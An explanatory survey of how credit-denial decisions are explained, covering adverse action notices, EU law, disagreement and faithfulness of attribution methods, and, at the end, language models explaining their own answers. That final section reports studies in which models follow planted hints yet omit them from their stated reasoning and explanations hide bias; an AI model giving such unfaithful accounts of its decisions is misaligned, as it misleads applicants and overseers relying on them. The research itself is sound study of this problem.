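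Upstart also planned, by the end of 2024, to have a language model draft the message for each group of features and a person revise it. The company doesn't explain which applicants it uses as the reference, how many reasons it gives or how often the direction check changes a letter. Shanklin and colleagues found that other vendors also provide less detail than the Wells Fargo researchers. They mention that FinRegLab, a research organization, tested commercial tools in 2023 with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess and used different criteria to judge the reasons.

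The reasons in a denial letter can be very brief. The CFPB's sample letter for a denial based on a credit score gives four, each a few words long: too few bank references, too little experience with credit, the number of recent inquiries, and "Type of occupation".

An applicant who is given "type of occupation" as a reason for denial doesn't learn what was wrong with their occupation or what they could do about it. In October 2020 the CFPB held an event at which teams from the financial industry proposed better notices. Some wanted the notices to list steps that would improve the applicant's chances next time. Others suggested chatbots or personalized videos.

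### Should a letter share out joint effects?

When Shapley values compare the applicant with a reference applicant who has no adverse features, a two-reason letter based on them lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the card-use entry would lower the score more than correcting either of those. Shanklin and colleagues built the example to ask whether this ranking is right.

The argument for it is that sharing the 4 points between the history and the card use avoids counting them twice. This makes sense if a "principal reason" is a factor that accounts for a large share of the difference between the two scores.

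But the law doesn't define "principal reason" this way. Creditors don't have to report how much each factor contributed, so the law doesn't require the numbers to add up. The notices are also supposed to help applicants find errors and improve their applications. For that purpose, a principal reason is one whose correction would make a large difference. By this definition, the history and the card use come first, since correcting either one alone would reverse the denial.

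If lenders rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, they can miss a reason for the denial. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is adverse. If both are, correcting one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Both factors would then score zero, and the letter might not mention the penalty. Shapley values would give each factor half of the penalty.

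Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, but they conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to justify letting the way it shares joint effects decide which reasons an applicant sees. A practical compromise would be to keep the Shapley ranking but add any factor whose correction alone would lead to approval. In the loan model, the letter would then list all four reasons, which is still within the number the CFPB considers helpful. In a model with dozens of features, the list could become too long.

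### How close the reference should be to the cutoff

Shanklin and colleagues are more definite about the reference. They favor comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because a denial letter explains why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation makes this comparison. The comparison also suits the notices' educational purpose, since applicants need to know where they fell short of the standard, not how they differ from the lender's safest customers.

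The Wells Fargo demonstration shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Its cutoff for denial was a default risk of 25%, but it compared applicants with a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature, which had a risk of only 1.6%. One denied applicant had a risk of 29.4%, which in log-odds is just 0.22 above the cutoff but 3.24 above the reference. The explanation divided up the whole gap of 3.24, attributing 59% to credit age and 36% to inquiries. About 93% of that gap lies between the reference and the cutoff, so most of the explanation concerned the difference between a very safe applicant and a barely acceptable one.

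Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference, and they discuss using the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. One difficulty they see is that the boundary between approval and denial is itself estimated from data. Another is that a reference that changes from applicant to applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

In the loan model, moving the reference closer to the cutoff changes the letter completely. The highest score that gets a loan is 5.5. Everyone with that score has both a delinquency and many inquiries, but none has both a short history and high card use. The denied applicant is no worse than they are on delinquency or inquiries, so the entire gap of 4 comes from history and card use. The second row of the table assumes equal numbers of the three kinds of applicant who score 5.5. The last two rows show what would happen with a different cutoff.

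| Compared with | H | U | D | Q | Reasons in a two-reason letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An applicant with no adverse features | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Those who only just qualify at a cutoff of 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Credit history, card use |
| Those who only just qualify at a cutoff of 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Those who only just qualify at a cutoff of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Inquiries |

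If adverse features are rare, comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants gives nearly the same result as the first row. So the CFPB's two example methods, combined with Shapley values, can produce letters for the same person that share no reasons.

A reference near the cutoff can still leave useful reasons out of the letter. With a cutoff of 7, the people who barely qualify have a short history, high card use and a delinquency, so the letter would name only the inquiries. An applicant whose card-use entry was wrong would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would lower the score further.

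There are also different ways to choose among people near the cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov tested two on simulated credit files, using a model that combined many decision trees and denied the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each denied applicant with 50 people who had only just qualified, chosen either at random or because the model's trees sorted them most like the applicant. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32% of denied applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true default probabilities changed it for only about 7%.

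One applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000:

| Factor | Compared with random people who just qualified | Compared with similar people who just qualified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, so card use couldn't explain the gap, but only about half of them had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, and they used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. They don't think there is a mathematical way to decide which comparison is correct, so the lender has to choose one and defend it.

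The random comparison also produced a second reason for denial, the length of the applicant's credit history, even though their oldest account was more than 24 years old. This happened because Sudjianto and Burakov built their simulation so that, among people with high card use, a newer file meant lower risk. A letter based on this comparison could cite "length of credit history" as a reason. The regulation wouldn't require it to say whether the history was too long or too short, and most people would wrongly assume it was too short.

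### What EU law requires

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the data that companies hold about people, gives those subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lenders could once argue that this right didn't apply when a credit agency calculated the score and the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An adviser to the court, the Advocate General, had proposed that explanations cover both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for the individual result. Górski cites two national courts, an appeal court in Amsterdam and an Austrian administrative court, that required only the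 general weights. He objects that a model might give income half the weight overall, while credit history decides a particular case.

The Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because people have to be able to understand the explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. After this ruling, general weights alone seem unlikely to be enough.

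Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since November 20, 2026, is more specific to lending. It gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give the lender their own point of view. Górski points out that this right has a lower threshold than the GDPR's, since the assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. He also thinks the content of the right is still vague. "Logic" could mean anything from a general description of the system to the formulas that produced the score.

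Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. However, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive rules it out for credit scoring. That conclusion is less certain for the mortgage applicant, because the directive doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage. If a bank employee makes the final decision and the score is only one consideration, the GDPR may not provide the right either, and Article 86 might then be the applicant's best option.

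### Does an explanation justify the decision?

Górski argues that lenders should give applicants a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. In Górski's view, even a perfectly accurate technical explanation wouldn't do this. Developers designed methods like LIME and SHAP to help them improve their models, and when researchers showed the output to lawyers, the lawyers weren't sure how to interpret it. Górski compares a credit model to a judge. People expect a judgment to justify the decision, not to describe which neurons fired in the judge's brain or how the judge's mind wandered.

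He adds that a court relying on an expert witness can't just say in its judgment that the expert has decided. Similarly, he thinks a bank relying on a credit score shouldn't be able to justify its decision by citing only the score. He thinks language models could eventually write fuller justifications, if fixed rules about common credit cases kept them from inventing facts.

Part of this objection applies only to raw technical output. A US denial letter doesn't contain weights or formulas, and "recent delinquency" is a reason most people understand. But the letter doesn't show that the delinquency was a good reason to deny the loan.

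Górski's proposal risks letting a lender write a convincing justification that has nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. Shanklin and colleagues explain that US law requires the actual reasons because a lender free to choose any acceptable one could cite a delinquency when it had really denied the loan because of the applicant's race. The comparison with judges is also limited, because a higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons are bad, but refuting a lender's justification won't change the applicant's score if the model never used those reasons. A justification therefore has to start from a faithful explanation and then show that the reasons it identifies are good ones.

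Sudjianto and Burakov offer a partial way to check the second step. Their "conditional weight of evidence" measures how much a factor adds to what the rest of the file already shows about the risk of default. Suppose 10% of people with otherwise identical files default, and taking an applicant's card use into account raises this to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this number isn't a reason for a denial, because it measures risk and not what the model did.

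The simulation's design made it possible to calculate the true values for the applicant with the 24-year credit history. The late payments added 2.01 to the log-odds of default and the revolving credit added 1.05, so either would have been a justified reason. The length of the credit history added only 0.04, although it was the second-largest reason in the comparison with random people who had just qualified. A real lender would have to estimate these values. In the simulation, the better of the main estimates was typically off by 0.09 to 0.18, which is accurate enough to flag a reason like the length of the credit history.

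## How far explanations match what the model computed

An explanation can fall short in three ways. It may misstate how the score depends on the entries in the applicant's file. It may get that dependence right but omit the steps the network took to reach the score. Or it may describe the model correctly even though the model's assessment of the applicant is wrong. Most research addresses the first problem, because anyone who can query a model can check how its score depends on the file.

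### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all expected the numbers to differ, because each method has its own scale. They were concerned when two explanations had different top features, ranked the top features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

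Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the loan model, the gradient and the Shapley values computed against an applicant with no adverse features share none of their top two features, so their feature agreement for k = 2 is zero.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that sorted criminal defendants into high and low risk using seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions very similarly,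 with a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain correctly, so that each method makes different errors. But some of the disagreement can arise without any method being wrong, because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how a small change in a feature would affect the output, and the second measures how much a feature contributed compared with a reference. In the loan model, both answers are correct, although they have no top feature in common.

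Users may not know which question a method answers. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or recency, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, so it can favor one that is unfaithful to the model.

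Fourteen of the participants had run into disagreements in their own work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb (such as a favorite method), five had no way to decide, and two measured faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure that 86% of practitioners either choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't make the explanations faithful, since the methods could all miss the same interaction between features.

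### Three measures of faithfulness

Measuring faithfulness seems a better way to choose, but the measures can disagree as well. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones. Explanation infidelity tests whether the numbers in an attribution predict how the score changes when someone alters the input:

infidelity = average of ( Σ φ(i)·I(i) − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ(i) is the number the explanation gives feature i, I is the alteration, s is the model's score and x is the applicant. The sum is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change, so lower infidelity is better.

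The other two measures test a set of features R that an explanation singles out, usually the top few:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, meaning the chosen features produce nearly the whole score without the others, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning the score drops sharply when the chosen features are removed. Both measures come from work on text, where "removing" means deleting words and s is the probability of the predicted class. Using log-odds for the loan model ranks the explanations in the same order as using probabilities would.

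The table shows the measures for two explanations of the denied applicant's score of 9.5. The features' gradients are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and their Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Removing a feature means switching it to the reference value. For each explanation, R is the set of its two highest-valued features.

| Measure | Gradient (names H and U) | Shapley values (name D and Q) | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
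| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 2 | Gradient |
| Infidelity, removing all four at once | 16 | 0 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency | 5.5 | 4 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness | 4 | 5.5 | Shapley |

Infidelity can rate the same explanation as accurate or inaccurate, depending on which changes to the input are tested. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing any one feature, but it predicts that removing all four will lower the score by 13.5, when the score can fall by at most 9.5.

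Sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree in the table, but they don't always. A third explanation, naming the short history and the delinquency, would have the worst sufficiency of the three, 6.5, because a short history adds nothing without high card use. It would also have the best comprehensiveness, 7, because removing the history also removes the effect of card use. Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with another four-feature model, constructing three explanations that each score best on a different measure. The explanation with a perfect infidelity of 0 scores worst on the other two measures.

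### Is "faithful" incomplete, or are the measures unreliable?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the explanation means. A letter that names two features could mean that the denial depended on them, or that they were enough to cause it. In the loan model, removing the history and the card use leads to approval, and so does removing the delinquency and the inquiries, so the denial depended on each pair. But neither pair was enough to cause it, because an applicant with only one pair scores 4 or 5.5 and gets the loan.

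Eight existing measures of how well an explanation matches what the model computed differ in three choices: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. This suggests that an auditor should justify each choice by what the explanation is for, rather than look for one correct measure.

Other researchers are more critical. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for graph neural networks, and cite tests borrowed from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, which showed that measures for saliency maps did not measure the same thing.

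The loan model supports Shanklin and colleagues, because every score in it is exact and the measures still disagree, so better measurement can't remove that kind of conflict. With real models, unreliable measurement is also a problem, and stating the claim precisely doesn't solve it. Deleting half the words of a sentence produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the text is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered.

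Their framework also leaves out some of the disagreement by design. It covers only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it's unsurprising that they all share one standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal steps would reject that standard.

### What attributions can't guarantee

Applicants often want to know whether slightly raising or lowering a feature would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can answer this no better than guessing, unless one knows more about the model.

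The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete, meaning it satisfies the efficiency axiom, and linear. In the paper, "linear" means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method gives each feature the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

The result also requires that the feature vary continuously and that the reference lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The model must come from a flexible family, one that can behave in any of the ways under consideration near the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

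An example with one feature shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose card use is now measured as a percentage of the card's limit, and the applicant uses 60% while the reference applicant uses 20%. Both models below follow straight lines between the points shown, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Card use | Score in model A | Score in model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 4 |
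| 55% | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 60% (applicant) | 3 | 3 |
| 65% | 3.38 | 2.5 |

Completeness requires card use to get 3 in both models, since that is the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. If the models also added separate terms for other features, linearity would keep card use at 3. But lowering card use to 55% reduces the score in model A and raises it in model B, so someone who sees only the 3 can't tell which model the lender has.

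The reverse can also happen, because the number for card use depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant as well as nearby. If model A gave the reference applicant a score of 1 instead of 0, card use would get 2 instead of 3, even if the model stayed the same between 55% and 65%.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behavior near the applicant and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible family contains a model that has both. They state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model belongs to a group in which an increase helps or to one in which it hurts. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule classifies the two groups correctly, each taken for the model on which it does worst. The theorem says that

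sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin without looking at the model gets one half on each, which already adds up to 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that lenders' actual models resemble model B. A lender can also rule out models like B by constraining card use in the way the Wells Fargo researchers constrained late payments. But the constraint then determines whether raising or lowering card use helps the applicant, so the attribution adds no information about that.

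Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks in the ordinary way on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They varied features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the attributions showed which direction raised the output. They also tested whether the attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

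SHAP is not defined as a way to predict the effect of small changes, but people use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem leaves several ways to get a reliable answer. If the model is linear, the common methods recover its behavior exactly. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient is reliable. And someone who can query the model can simply try the changes in question. For a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate L, n random queries detect whether one feature matters with a probability of at least

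1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of changes to the feature and ε is the smallest effect worth detecting. They never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five queries find a feature that matters more than 90% of the time. For ten features changing together, the number rises to about 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

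Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object that Shapley values can rank a feature first even when it is irrelevant to the decision. They define relevance through logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

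The loan model has two such sets. Both contain the history and the card use, and the third feature is either the delinquency or the inquiries, so all four features are relevant. Anchors could return the same rules, but it relies on sampling, whereas the logical method proves that its rules always hold. That proof can require a lot of computation for large models.

Their main example has four yes/no features. The model returns 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The last three features guarantee this output by themselves, so the first is irrelevant. Yet the first feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12.

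The first feature gets credit because the calculation averages over all 16 possible inputs. The output is 1 for 3 of the 16, and all 3 are among the 8 inputs whose first feature is 0. Learning that the first feature is 0 therefore doubles the expected output, although the feature makes no difference once the other three are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes/no features that don't always return the same answer:

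| Problem | Functions with the problem for at least one input |
| --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature gets a value other than zero | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% |

These percentages make the problems look more common than they are, because a function counts if a problem occurs on just one of its 16 inputs. Of the roughly one million pairs of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10% and ranked first in at most 0.2%. Most of these functions are also nothing like a credit model.

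*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already listed such problems, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes/no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that critics could object to the original examples because they might be rare and because they treat classes as numbers.

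The most important reply comes from the same research group. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault lies in v(S), the rule that assigns a value to each set of features, rather than in Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley values and replaces that rule. The group still criticizes ordinary SHAP. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call the use of Shapley values in explainable AI a prime example of a provable lack of rigor.

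Choosing a different reference also fixes the main example. Every input that returns 1 has a first feature of 0, and so does the input being explained. When it is compared with any of those inputs instead of the average of all 16, the first feature doesn't differ and gets a score of zero. The misranking came from comparing the input with an average that includes many inputs with the same outcome.

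A similar problem can arise in the loan model when someone explains the score to answer a question about the decision. Suppose the lender denied every application that scored above 2.75. The delinquency alone would guarantee a denial, and so would the history and the card use together. The inquiries add 2.5 and could never change the decision, but they would have a higher Shapley value for the score than the history or the card use, which get 2 each. Shapley values for the yes/no decision would correctly give the inquiries zero.

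### Two computations with the same outputs

Even an explanation that correctly predicts the score for every possible application may not describe how the network computes it. Consider two ways to compute the part of the loan score that depends on the history and the card use:

network 1: 4 · [ H − max(0, H − U) ]

network 2: 4 · [ U − max(0, U − H) ]

Network 1 applies a penalty for a short history, then cancels it if card use is low. Network 2 applies a penalty for high card use, then cancels it if the history is long. Both always return four times the smaller of H and U, even for values between 0 and 1. For yes/no features, this equals 4·H·U.

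LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches can't distinguish the two networks, however many queries they use. These methods rely only on outputs, and the networks give the same output for every input, so any difference between the explanations could only come from random sampling.

A method that uses the internal units can distinguish the two networks. The unit that calculates the refund outputs zero for both the denied applicant and the reference. If DeepLIFT passes nothing back through such a unit, it gives all 4 points to the history in network 1 and all 4 to the card use in network 2. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this sensitivity to internal structure a flaw. It is a flaw if the explanation is meant to show how the decision depends on the file, but not if it is meant to show the network's internal steps.

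Applicants can usually ignore a model's intermediate steps, but a regulator might care about them. One network could combine postcode and first name into an estimate of ethnicity and then penalize the estimate, while another penalized the same combinations of postcode and name directly. The two networks would make identical decisions, but only the first would contain an estimate of ethnicity. Randomization tests are too coarse to find that estimate, so someone would have to examine the network's units or intervene on them, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

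Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, agree with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that faithful post hoc explanation is paradoxical. A perfectly faithful and complete explanation would be equal to the original model, which would then no longer be a black box. This argument is convincing for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against a narrow claim about one decision. For example, it can be exactly true that an application would have been approved with lower card use, even if nobody understands the network that rejected it.

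### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

A perfectly faithful explanation can still mislead someone who reads it as a description of the world. Stefan Haufe and colleagues make this point about suppressor variables in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). A suppressor has no statistical association with the outcome but helps a model by removing noise from another feature.

Suppose a card balance consists of lasting debt and recent holiday spending. Lasting debt predicts default, while holiday spending is unrelated to both default and lasting debt. The file doesn't record lasting debt, only the total balance and the holiday spending. The best formula subtracts one from the other:

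score = balance − holiday spending

Amounts are in thousands of dollars above or below the average. One applicant has a lasting debt of 2 and holiday spending of −1, so the balance is 2 + (−1) = 1 and the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. With the average applicant as the baseline, the explanation assigns 1 to the balance and 1 to the low holiday spending. It therefore attributes half of the extra risk to low holiday spending, although people who spend little on the holidays default no more often than others in this example.

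The explanation is faithful because the model does use holiday spending, as it should. But it would be a mistake to conclude that low holiday spending is a sign of risk. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proposes a definition to prevent this mistake, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* summarizes studies in which various popular methods gave credit to suppressors. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how one defines v(S), but using conditional averages doesn't solve the problem in the holiday example. If lasting debt and holiday spending are normally distributed with equal variance, the conditional Shapley value of holiday spending is 0.75 instead of 1.

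*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes how a doctor might reject a model that works well because an explanation gives a lot of weight to a measurement the doctor knows is unrelated to the disease. The paper adds that it's hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

Whether this is a defect depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data, as in the dispute over conditional Shapley values. Haufe and colleagues' definition suits a researcher looking for the causes of default, but applying it to a denial letter could hide a factor that the lender used.

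### Why an attribution can't show that a decision was wrong

An attribution is calculated from the model, the applicant's file and a reference, without information about what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan. Two rejected applicants with identical files therefore receive identical explanations, even if only one would have repaid the loan and so was rejected by mistake. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) attributes a similar conclusion to three researchers in Germany, who found that for mathematical reasons the most popular methods can't show people whether the decision about them was wrong.

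An explanation can help someone find an error in the data used for a decision. If it cites high credit card use and the applicant has no credit card, the file is wrong. But the applicant has to recognize the mistake from their own knowledge. The explanation alone can't reveal it, because the model would have made the same calculation if the entry had been correct.

Measures of explanation quality don't reveal unfairness either. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict alleged human rights violations from 11,000 court cases. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty left the differences between demographic groups unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A control version with shuffled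 word pairs had the same effect. They conclude that people have to measure a model's fairness directly.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

A developer who wants to fix a model has good reason to seek the most accurate explanation, but a lender that has to explain a denial may prefer one that is hard to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2022) discusses this conflict of interest. There is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare with, so the party that produces one can choose the method, its settings and the reference. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper for the point that this ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are difficult to contest.

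In the loan model, changing the reference alone replaces one pair of reasons with the other, and both pairs are calculated correctly. A lender worried about errors in its card-use data could choose the explanation that doesn't mention card use. The applicant would see two true statements about the model and no sign that the lender could have sent a different letter.

An explanation is weak evidence that a decision was sound if the lender could choose the explanation method and the reference after seeing the application, because the lender could probably have found an acceptable explanation for an unsound decision too. It's stronger evidence if the lender had to choose both beforehand. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

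Outside access to the model would help more than a better attribution method. An auditor with access could check the claim that lower card use would have led to approval just by changing that entry and running the model again. The auditor could check the claim that the delinquency contributed 3 of the 9.5 points only after agreeing with the lender on a method and a reference.

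## Language models that explain their own decisions

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write its own explanation, whereas LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches have to be run on a credit model from the outside. A lender that uses an LLM to assess applications can ask it why it recommended a denial. The answer will be easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but it may be no more faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

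### How a language model answers "why"

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. When someone asks the model why it denied an application, the question is added to the text and the model continues in the same way. It has no separate function for looking up how it computed the first answer. Most systems store some intermediate values from earlier steps, which later steps can use, so the explanation may reflect the original computation, but it isn't guaranteed to.

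The model also learned from text written by people, including many explanations of why lenders turn applicants down. It is therefore likely to cite "recent delinquency" for the applicant in the loan model, whatever actually determined the decision. A second language model that had no part in the decision would probably produce a similar explanation if given the same file, marked "denied". The first model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it decided.

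Language models can produce explanations in three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the model does | What could make the text faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation afterwards | Decides, then writes reasons when asked | Stored values from the first computation, if later steps use them |
| Chain of thought | Writes out its reasoning, then an answer | The answer can depend on the written steps |
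| Narration | Turns another model's attributions into sentences | The numbers in the prompt |

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer and can use it to reach the answer, so a chain of thought isn't strictly a post hoc explanation. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways a language model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful. The explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and gives the woman a 74% chance of being more qualified. If sex or age influenced that estimate and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills,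 it is incomplete. If those skills didn't influence the estimate, it is also unsound.

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its answer by changing the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to rewrite questions with one concept changed, such as a person's sex, and estimated how much each concept affected the answers. Matton then compared these effects with the concepts that the explanations implied were important. Some explanations hid social bias, and some on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

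### Tests with planted hints

Most tests of written reasoning plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, and in another, the prompt suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cue, then argued for their answer step by step without mentioning the cue. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

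Those models are long out of date, and neither was a reasoning model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a note offering improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

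*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs that included one. In these cases, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

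None of the 12 models is among the strongest today, and their rates vary too widely to predict the rate for a newer one. The rates also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of a user's suggestion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which often leaves out more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed an open-weight model's answer:

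| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

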